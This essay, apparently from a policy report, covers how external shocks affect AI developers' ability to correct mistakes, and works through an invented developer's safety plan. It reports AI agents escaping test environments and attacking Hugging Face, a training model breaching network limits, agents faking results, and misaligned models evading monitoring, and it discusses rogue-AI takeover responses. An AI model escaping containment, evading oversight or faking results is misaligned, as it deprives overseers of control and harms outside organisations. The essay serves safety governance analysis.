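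Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that tests models, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't change its defenses that fast. When SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks, the model refused none. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. GLM-5.2's willingness to do such tasks makes it dangerous, but it may also make the model useful to defenders, who have to study attacks to stop them.

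In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) doubts that openness helps defenders overall. An attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to protect every weak point and can't yet trust AI tools with the most important systems. Zhang cites an early survey in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

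Hugging Face has skilled engineers and plenty of chips, so its experience is weak evidence of what a small hospital could do. But it does show that restricting open models has drawbacks for safety as well as for business. The argument for openness is strongest for models that add little to what criminals can already do. For a model that crosses a new threshold of danger, most of the benefits would remain if its developer delayed open release by several months and let selected researchers and defenders use it first.

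### A misaligned system running in many places

All these defences assume that the danger comes from people who misuse a model. Toner says her argument doesn't cover a model that pursues harmful goals of its own. People have long experience of adapting to new weapons and crimes, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

Copies of a model share its faults, so if thousands of businesses build products on the same open model, the same situation could make all those products fail at once, even if the copies never communicate. The original developer can publish a repair, but each business has to install it. If the model has learned to evade monitoring, the products built on it will have that ability too.

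| Defence | Against criminals with a copy | Against a misaligned system running in many places |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Useful if the crime needs the missing knowledge | Removes some dangerous knowledge, but doesn't correct the system's goals |
| Removal from hosting sites | Stops casual users | Slows new downloads, but running copies continue |
| Checks by cloud companies | Weak, since one server may be enough | Stronger if the system needs many chips, unless it breaks into other people's computers |
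| Prosecution | Deters some people | Can make owners switch off their copies, but can't deter the system |
| Protected targets | Useful against each separate attack | Useful, but the system may attack many targets at once |
| Stronger closed models | Useful where defenders have the advantage | Useful only if people can trust the defending model |

The last row is particularly worrying because, as Pilz and colleagues note, advanced models that are hard to control are also hard to use for defence. A careful developer might recognise that a model is uncontrollable and never deploy it, but as training gets cheaper, someone else will eventually be able to build a similar one.

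Researchers don't agree on how much open release adds to this danger. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse than closed ones do. The comparison is reasonable because a closed model could also escape, but its developer could at least shut down the copies on its own servers. The lack of evidence is also weak reassurance, because the event hasn't happened.

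The online essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses whether better-protected targets could stop even a superintelligence. If they could, open weights would no longer threaten human survival, and people would also be safer from criminals, hostile states and ambitious companies. The work is worth funding for that reason, but it would be unwise to rely on such defenses, because the defenders would have to foresee the attacks of something that plans better than they do.

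RAND has examined what a government could do in an emergency. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a rogue system that has spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. The paper looks at three responses that one country could, in principle, carry out quickly and alone:

- Explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area.
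- Shut down the global internet, so that copies of the system can't communicate or spread.
- Release specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) summarises the conclusion that nuclear explosions, an internet shutdown and a specialised AI are all unreliable ways to stop a rogue AI. Nuclear explosions could provoke retaliation. The internet has no central switch, so a complete shutdown is nearly impossible, and even an attempt could devastate the economy. The specialised AI would have to be strong enough to beat the rogue system and still obey its makers.

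The first two responses could also disable other ways of correcting the mistake. Engineers couldn't send repairs over a dead network, and hospitals would lose their electronics when they needed them most. A plan that lists such a response as its last safeguard should therefore exclude every other safeguard that needs power or a connection.

A government would also have to identify its attacker. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, players found they needed to establish who or what was responsible before they could plan an international response. Officials who mistook the agents for a foreign military operation might attack another country while the copies kept running.

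Cloud companies could shut down the copies on their own machines, which would do much less damage. For this to work in an emergency, they would need to have already set up a way to recognise the model, even in altered form, and agreed on who can give the order. Copies on private or hijacked computers would still be out of reach.

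## Shocks that may add chances to correct mistakes

Some shocks may give people more chances to correct mistakes. After a frightening accident, managers may accept delays they had refused before, and lawmakers may give a regulator the power to halt a model. A shortage of chips or money could slow every developer at once, so each could test for longer without falling behind.

The hope that shocks will add chances to correct mistakes rests largely on warning shots, which are harmful or alarming events, short of catastrophe, that could prompt stronger safeguards. Political scientists have studied similar events in other fields and found that many crises change very little.

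### When a crisis changes policy

In the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington to learn why governments suddenly take up some issues and ignore others. He concluded in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposals and political moods develop mostly independently. Policy changes when all three come together during what he called a policy window. These windows close quickly, so people who want change prepare proposals beforehand and wait for a problem that fits them.

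Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) looked at the events that open policy windows. He defined a "focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, that causes harm or suggests worse harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn about at about the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 is an example. Anyone with a television could see the oil and knew that a tanker had run aground. Congress had been arguing about oil-spill bills for more than a decade, and environmental groups were ready to campaign for one. The Oil Pollution Act, which phased out single-hulled tankers, became law in August 1990.

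The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was more ambiguous. Opponents of nuclear power said it proved that reactors were dangerous, while supporters pointed out that little radiation had escaped. An event that both sides can cite as evidence may only make each side more certain.

A warning shot is most likely to change policy if its cause is visible, someone has a workable proposal ready, and organised advocates push for that proposal. An undetected theft of a model's weights, for example, creates no opportunity to change policy.

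### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on systems meant to keep them off the internet. The AI agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, trying to work out how to get past a hacking test.

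OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on the company's own technical account. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible, so there was no customer deployment to withdraw.

The break-in was an external shock for everyone except OpenAI, for whom it was a failure of its own models. Google's models, for example, had no part in it, but Google's staff, customers and regulators now had a new reason to worry about them. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, an expert told CBS News that events inside AI companies now clearly affect everyone outside them.

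### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that after the break-in the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company then let the jobs resume one by one as it secured them. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run.

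New monitoring rules came with the August pause. An alert should go out within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the job unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The September escape tested these rules a month later, when a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. If staff had kept to the 30-minute limit after the alert, the job would have stopped within about 45 minutes of the escape, rather than running for nearly three hours after it. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet.

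OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the company also decided not to resume training the escaped model, and to start a new run with better alignment training instead. This was more expensive than closing the gap in containment and continuing the original run.

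OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases followed on 28 September. After a team writes the safety case for a training run, a colleague must look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the senior reviewers include the chief scientist and the head of safety, and that any of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time. These rules make a halt less dependent on one busy person. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the documents may fall well short of those that aviation or nuclear power requires.

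Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI stopped giving frontier models any internet access during training in October. By November, it also had a central system for halting research jobs. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that the system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. This design is useful in a shock because frontier models in research stop producing output if the halting system itself fails.

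### Which changes lasted, and which would have come anyway

OpenAI had a separate reason to slow down in August. It had concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's safety framework already required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

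A company has reasons to describe its caution as planned, and the break-in probably made the framework harder to ignore. But the break-in doesn't explain everything that followed. The table gives a rough judgement of each change.

| Change | In force in November 2026? | Likely without the two escapes? |
|---|---|---|
| August pause | No, it was temporary | Partly, because of Astra |
| September pause | No, it was temporary | No |
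| Monitoring of most uses of frontier models | Yes, and more widely than in August | Partly, since OpenAI already monitored the work it considered riskiest |
| Training without internet access | Yes | Probably not so soon |
| Central system for halting jobs | Yes | Probably not so soon |
| Safety cases for training | Partly, as a standard to work towards | Possibly, since other industries use them |

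The pauses got the most attention, but the more routine engineering changes have lasted longer and may matter more. But November is only four months after the break-in, and the safeguards have not yet been tested by a rival's release that put OpenAI clearly behind.

Anthropic offers a rough comparison, since it learned of the same event but did not cause it. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. TechSpot reports that Anthropic has also admitted that its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. The comparison suggests that a warning shot changes the company that caused it more than other companies, even when the others have similar problems.

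### Politics after the break-in

OpenAI's public position changed a lot over the summer. *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) reported that Altman was in Washington in late July to push for the speedy rollout of OpenAI's latest model. On 9 September, Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements and for international standards that would determine when development should slow or stop. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), he used Kingdon's term "policy window" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

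Lehane also endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessments, AI auditors, young people's use of chatbots and the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. This fits the pattern Kingdon described, since all four bills already existed. The state legislature had already passed them, so the endorsement came late, but it could still help if the governor was undecided. Lehane attributed the change of mind to the recent jump in AI capabilities rather than to the break-in.

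Lawmakers also reacted to incidents at several companies. By 10 August, they were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. The Senate opened an investigation into the break-in. Bills and investigations can create authority to halt a model, but by that date neither had shown that anyone outside a company could stop a dangerous training run within hours.

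Proposals to slow down together made less progress. Siddiqui noted that rivals might not agree to the joint pause that Altman had raised with staff, and OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competitors who agree to sell less of something usually break the law, so a joint slowdown may need a government's permission. No such permission was in place in July, and the later proposals for shared capability thresholds still included no way to enforce them.

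### Shocks that slow everyone

A chip shortage could slow AI developers even without an agreement to slow down. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so losing its factories would delay nearly everyone building data centres.

The RAND growth rates used earlier (fivefold a year for training computation and threefold for efficiency) give an idea of the delay. Suppose that training computation stops growing and efficiency keeps improving as before. A fourfold step in effective compute, which used to take

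log 4 / log 15 ≈ 0.51 years

or about six months, now takes

log 4 / log 3 ≈ 1.26 years

or about fifteen. Developers would have nine more months to study each model before building one that much stronger.

The real delay could be longer, because researchers need chips for the experiments that improve efficiency. It could also be shorter at first, because a developer that uses a tenth of its chips for its largest training run can serve fewer customers and use half its chips for the run instead. That fivefold increase would replace a year of the lost growth without the developer buying any more chips.

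The cause of the shortage matters even more. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, the chipmaker TSMC had more than 70 percent of its equipment working again within ten hours, so a natural disaster might add very little time. A long interruption is more likely to come from a blockade or a war, and the extra nine months would then come during an international crisis. American officials might fear that their country's lead would shrink as its chips aged, while Chinese officials might see a chance to catch up using their own, less advanced factories. If either government started a crash program and cut testing from three months to two weeks, the slower growth would not restore the missing tests.

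A collapse in investment looks safer because it need not make any government suspect an enemy. Developers that couldn't raise money would buy fewer chips and train fewer large models. But a company running out of money may cut monitoring before products, because monitoring brings in no revenue. If the company fails, its creditors may sell its model weights to the highest bidder.

The chips would also survive the crash. After the dot-com crash of 2000, several companies that had laid fibre-optic cables went bankrupt, and others bought the cables cheaply. AI chips lose their value faster than cables, but a state-backed developer could still buy a data centre at a discount while its private rivals stopped expanding. A shortage of money therefore slows careful developers while it lasts, and may help less careful ones.

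### When an alarm speeds up the race

The response to DeepSeek-R1 suggests that a shock can instead push developers to speed up. DeepSeek published the model's weights on 20 January 2025, and its abilities surprised people who had assumed Chinese developers were much further behind. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry, and Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some releases. Amodei argued for tighter controls on chip exports.

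R1 met all the conditions for a focusing event. The cause was visible, because anyone could try the model. Powerful companies and officials already supported two ready proposals, which were to build faster and to keep chips away from China. Kingdon's account explains why a crisis helps whichever solution is already prepared, and in January 2025 the best-prepared solutions weren't about safety.

Proving that R1 sped up the race is as hard as proving that the 2026 break-in slowed it down. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, a day after R1 came out, so they must have been planning it long before. OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, but Altman had said on 17 January, before R1's release, that it would be ready in about two weeks. R1 clearly changed what leaders said, but it may have changed their schedules less.

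A warning shot that reveals a dangerous capability can also increase demand for it. If officials learn that one company's agents can break into well-defended systems, some will want safeguards, but others will want to use the agents themselves. One committee could therefore cite the same report to support a testing law that another cites to support a larger military budget.

### Narrow lessons and explanations

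People may also learn the wrong lesson from a shock. After hijackers took over four planes on 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors designed to resist being forced open from outside. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain, killing 150 people. The doors were a sensible defence against hijackers, but they made it harder to stop a dangerous pilot who was already in the cockpit.

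After July, OpenAI focused heavily on isolating its models, and in September a model escaped through another gap. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had warned that better security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable. Closing each gap is worthwhile but doesn't explain why the agents were looking for gaps.

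According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants companies to investigate the root causes of the worst ones, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work and allowed to run the models involved and examine their training data. OpenAI's September guidelines also call for experiments to find root causes, but the company would run those itself.

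Other warnings have led to hardly any change. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an online essay, calls it surprising that the Hugging Face break-in surprised anyone. It cites a May 2026 report by the security company Dragos about hackers who used Claude to break into a Mexican water utility. The hackers hadn't planned to attack the equipment that runs the waterworks, but Claude identified it as a valuable target and worked out a possible way in. The attempt failed, and it became public through a technical report about a crime with human culprits. It was a poor focusing event by Birkland's definition, even though it revealed something important about the model.

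Companies can usually explain an incident as somebody else's problem. When one of Meta's models hacked an outside system, the explanation was that an independent testing company had set up the test wrongly. That may well be true, but a capable model will sooner or later encounter another badly configured system. Incidents can also become so frequent that they stop drawing attention. By late September, TechSpot was writing that almost every day brought another story of an agent going rogue.

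### Telling a helpful shock from a harmful one

Someone testing a correction plan can ask three things about a shock that is supposed to help:

- Does it leave control of the weights intact? If it doesn't, better laws and more cautious managers will apply only to later models.
- Does it affect all rivals alike? If only one developer slows down, it loses its lead.
- Does it arrive when a remedy is ready? If nobody has a suitable proposal, people will use the window for something else or let it close.

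The table applies these questions to the shocks above.

| Shock | Control of the weights | Effect on rivals | Remedies that were or would be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | No reported loss | Uneven: OpenAI paused and others didn't | Better monitoring and isolation, but no joint slowdown |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Lost for R1, intact for closed models | Uneven: it shrank the American lead | Faster development and chip controls |
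| Earthquake in Taiwan | Intact | Fairly even, but probably brief | Longer tests, if developers choose to use the time |
| Blockade of Taiwan | At risk if governments seize models or spy more | Uneven: it depends on who has chips | Mostly military plans |
| Collapse in investment | At risk if a failing developer sells its weights | Uneven: state-backed developers keep going | Few, since there is less money for safety too |

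Only the earthquake does reasonably well on all three counts, and its effect might not last long enough to matter. The break-in improved one company's safeguards but didn't slow the field as a whole. A plan that counts on a warning shot should therefore specify which safeguard is expected to follow and who would have to adopt it. If that safeguard is a pause by every leading developer, the events of 2026 give little reason to score it as available.

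## Preparing for shocks in advance, with one plan worked through

Since a developer can't count on a shock that helps, it has to prepare for harmful ones before they happen. Larkfield is an invented developer, and all the figures about it are made up. Its plan for correcting mistakes has five parts:

- It expects to stay six months ahead of every rival, counting from the first restricted release of its newest model.
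- It releases each model in three stages of two months, first to organisations that maintain critical software, then to customers whose identity it has checked, and then to the public.
- Its security meets RAND's SL3, which should stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees but not leading state-backed hackers.
- Its board can halt training or withdraw a model.
- It has set a series of capability levels. When a finished model reaches a new level, Larkfield runs the tests it has written for that level before training anything stronger.

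Even before any shock, the plan has no time to spare, because the rollout takes six months and the lead lasts six months.

### Five shocks to Larkfield

These are the shocks, each of which happens separately:

- **Theft:** a rival state copies Larkfield's newest model and runs it in its own data centres.
- **Open release:** a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model four months into Larkfield's rollout, two months earlier than expected.
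- **Algorithmic gain:** Larkfield's researchers find a method that makes training five times as efficient.
- **State takeover:** the government takes charge of Larkfield's models, puts copies on classified networks and forbids staff to discuss them.
- **Leadership crisis:** two groups of directors each claim to run the company, and a judge needs six weeks to decide between them.

The table applies the test procedure to each shock. It compares each condition with the day before the shock and assumes a harm that becomes irreversible within a month, so a power that takes six weeks to restore counts as lost.

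| Condition | Theft | Open release | Algorithmic gain | State takeover | Leadership crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive control of the weights | Lost | Intact | Weakened | Lost | Weakened |
| A lead over rivals | Lost | Lost | Intact | Weakened | Weakened |
| Predictable steps | Intact | Intact | Lost | Weakened | Intact |
| Someone with the power to halt | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Lost |
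| Working levers outside the developer | Weakened | Weakened | Intact | Lost | Intact |

After a theft, Larkfield's board can still halt its own model but not the copy. Cloud companies can refuse to run the copy, but a state with its own data centres doesn't need them.

The rival's open release doesn't affect Larkfield's servers, but it makes a halt harder because customers can leave for an equally capable model. The directors still have the authority to order a halt but are less willing to use it. Regulators can slow the spread of the rival's model but can't reverse it.

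The algorithmic gain does more damage than you might expect to a plan that tests by capability. Suppose an ordinary training run triples effective compute and takes Larkfield up one level. With the new method, the same run multiplies it by

3 × 5 = 15

which is more than the ninefold increase that would take it up two levels. Larkfield has written tests only for the next level, and it doesn't run them until training ends. Those tests may be too easy to tell the board that it should halt. SL3 security may also be too weak for the new model, since states will want it more.

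Under a state takeover, the lead still exists, but officials decide whether to use it for testing. They can also halt the model, and perhaps all other developers' models too.

SL3 should stop one disgruntled employee from taking the weights. It may not stop a group, because two employees who both plan to join a rival can approve each other's access. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together. External controls such as court orders still work in a leadership crisis because they bind the company regardless of who is running it.

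### What Larkfield would have to report

Outsiders can act only on what they know, so the last row of the table depends partly on reporting rules. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

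In the European Union, developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI accept broader duties. Under the copy in *AI Act Documents*, they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, and two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

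| Event at Larkfield | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| A state steals the weights and nobody is hurt | No report | 5 days |
| Its agents break into another company and nobody is hurt | Probably no report | 5 days |
| Its model causes a death through a cyberattack it carries out unsupervised | Depends on the scale of the harm and whether Larkfield had lost control | 10 days for the death, 5 for the attack |
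| Training becomes five times as efficient | No incident report | No incident report |
| Two boards claim to run the company | No incident report | No incident report |

The second row is based on a real case. In August 2026, a California emergency official told lawmakers that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this also demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer may not know whether an incident meets that test until someone has investigated it, and a report is supposed to prompt that investigation.

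New York and Illinois define these incidents the same way. New York's deadline is only 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but a short deadline doesn't help if the event isn't on the list.

SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier, so the law can miss frontier models. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet the law's definition of a large frontier developer, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). An algorithmic gain widens this gap in coverage. If Larkfield had planned a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, the new method would let it build the same model with 6 × 10^25, and the law would no longer cover it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January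 2027 whether to change the definition.

A state takeover exposes another gap, because SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk.

Enforcement is uncertain too. The chair of the California committee that examined the break-in said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The watchdog group the Midas Project complained that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

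The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to models, require developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding that the office responsible has too few staff and too little money planned for the job.

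Several proposals aim to close these gaps. Arnold and Llerena propose making theft and loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt, with a short notice first and the details after the emergency. After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also say in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

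### What developers tell each other

None of these reports goes automatically to the companies that might be attacked next. SB 53 lets officials pass them to the governor, lawmakers, state agencies and the federal government, and it exempts the reports from public records requests.

Developers can communicate privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress by the group's director, describes a voluntary agreement among all six to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Three of the members run very large cloud services, so they could look for stolen copies on their own machines.

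The testimony mentions no deadline for warning other members. Moonshot, Z.ai and xAI aren't members. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. A company's lawyers could easily spend more time on that question than a thief needs to copy the weights.

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five state lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called on developers to go further and negotiate a shared framework for pacing development, which third parties could verify. An agreement to give warnings would be much easier to reach, because nobody would have to slow down.

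### Choosing the hedges

Larkfield chooses five precautions. Some make a shock less likely and others limit the damage.

**Stronger security before the next capability step.** Larkfield decides not to train past the next capability level until it reaches SL4. Reaching SL4 delays its next model by two months, which cuts that model's lead from six months to four, and slows researchers' daily work. Control of the weights would then stay intact in a leadership crisis, because hardware limits on outgoing data don't depend on staff loyalty.

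Better security changes nothing in the theft column, which covers what happens after a theft has succeeded. Its main benefit is to make a theft from Larkfield less likely, so anyone who judged the precautions only by the table would undervalue it. Control after an algorithmic gain stays weakened, since SL4 wouldn't stop a top-priority operation by a major state.

**Shorter stages, with early access for defenders.** Larkfield cuts each stage to one month. It also gives the organisations that maintain critical software access a month before the first stage, while it finishes its own tests. If the open model arrives in month four, they have had five months with Larkfield's model. With two months needed to repair a flaw and distribute the fix, that leaves

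5 − 2 = 3 months

to find flaws, compared with two under the old plan. The rollout is also finished by then. The lead after an open release therefore improves from lost to weakened.

The change matters even more for the next model, whose lead is only four months. If a rival again arrives two months early, defenders still have one month to find flaws, whereas the old plan would have left them none. But the change gives Larkfield less time to notice faults that develop slowly, such as flattery, and requires it to trust outsiders with a model it hasn't fully tested.

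**More than one body can halt a model.** An outside safety committee gets the power to pause any model for 30 days, and to renew the pause once, without the board's consent. The cloud company that hosts Larkfield's models agrees in advance to carry out a halt order from either body, so a halt doesn't depend on staff who may be about to resign. In a leadership crisis, the power to halt is then weakened rather than lost. The committee can pause a model for longer than the judge needs, but it can't order repairs.

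The committee has to receive test results directly from the people who run the tests. If both bodies rely on the same executive's summary, one misleading summary can disable both. More bodies also mean more false alarms. If each wrongly halts a model once every two years, Larkfield should expect about one mistaken halt a year.

Larkfield can start from the EU code, which calls for a committee or independent council to oversee risk, and for an executive who monitors risk without also running research or product development. But overseeing risk doesn't necessarily include the power to stop a training run, so Larkfield has to put that power in writing.

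Larkfield and other developers promise to warn each other and the main cloud companies within 24 hours of discovering that model weights have been stolen or agents have escaped. The Hugging Face break-in shows why this could help. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the break-in to OpenAI's own tests. With a standing arrangement, Hugging Face would have known whom to ask.

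This precaution changes no entry in the table, because a state that runs the stolen model in its own data centres can ignore every warning. It would do more against a criminal group that rents chips. It is still worth having because it costs little more than legal advice and someone to answer the phone at night. However, Larkfield will sometimes have to tell competitors about embarrassing failures.

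Larkfield keeps money and computing power in reserve for a pause. It spends $500 million a month, so a three-month reserve is $1.5 billion. If investors could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, holding that reserve costs them $150 million a year. Larkfield also keeps a tenth of its chips on work it can interrupt, so it can switch them to testing at once.

With the reserve, the directors can afford to halt after an open release, so that entry becomes intact. A pause also needs a trigger, so Larkfield starts checking a saved copy of each model every week during training. After an algorithmic gain, it can then stop at the next level, where its tests still work. The power to halt becomes intact for that shock too. Predictable steps improve only from lost to weakened, because Larkfield still has to write tests for the levels above.

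Few developers publish what their precautions cost, but OpenAI has. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a figure of 20 percent, which applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. At the same rate, if Larkfield monitored work that used 30 percent of its computing power, its total computing costs would rise by about 6 percent.

A reserve doesn't guarantee that a pause will last long enough. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at the time.

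### Warning signs and what to do about them

A warning sign is useful only if somebody has already decided how to respond to it. OpenAI's August 2026 monitoring rule is a good model because staff have to pause the run after an alert unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. Larkfield does something similar for each shock.

| Shock | Sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Twice the usual amount of data leaves the servers that hold the weights in any hour | Security staff cut the connection at once. If they can't explain the transfer within a day, Larkfield treats the weights as stolen and warns the others |
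| Open release | An open model matches Larkfield's previous model on a private test, or a rival announces a date for publishing weights | Larkfield gives more defenders access that week and keeps its own tests at full length |
| Algorithmic gain | A saved copy reaches the score forecast for the finished model before the run is half over | The head of testing pauses the run that day and tests the copy |
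| State takeover | Officials ask for copies on classified networks, or ask Larkfield to skip a test | The board asks for a written agreement on who can halt the model and which independent agency will see the test results |
| Leadership crisis | The head of safety leaves and nobody has the same powers 30 days later, or directors learn of an incident from the press | The outside committee interviews the safety staff and rehearses a halt |

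The thresholds are guesses that Larkfield should adjust after practice. If the data alarm goes off every day, staff will start to ignore it. A thief could stay below its threshold by copying slowly, so Larkfield also needs a limit on the weekly total.

Larkfield has to act early in a state takeover. Once officials are in charge, it has little to bargain with, and its staff may not be allowed to tell anyone that a test failed.

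Larkfield could record these signs in a document it may already have to write. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. The framework says that OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. An external shock is one such condition.

### The table with the hedges in place

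Entries in bold have improved.

| Condition | Theft | Open release | Algorithmic gain | State takeover | Leadership crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive control of the weights | Lost | Intact | Weakened | Lost | **Intact** |
| A lead over rivals | Lost | **Weakened** | Intact | Weakened | Weakened |
| Predictable steps | Intact | Intact | **Weakened** | Weakened | Intact |
| Someone with the power to halt | Weakened | **Intact** | **Intact** | Weakened | **Weakened** |
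| Working levers outside the developer | Weakened | Weakened | Intact | Lost | Intact |

The number of lost entries falls from seven to four, all under theft and state takeover. Larkfield can't recall a stolen copy or regain the lead it lost to the thief, whatever it spends afterwards. It can make theft less likely and help protect the people and systems that someone might attack with the copy.

A state takeover is the only shock that damages every condition and leaves Larkfield's precautions unable to improve any of them. The outside committee can't overrule the government, and the reserve can't pay for a pause that officials forbid. Only the government could improve these conditions, for example by accepting independent review. Larkfield can ask for that while it still controls its models, but it can't make the government agree.
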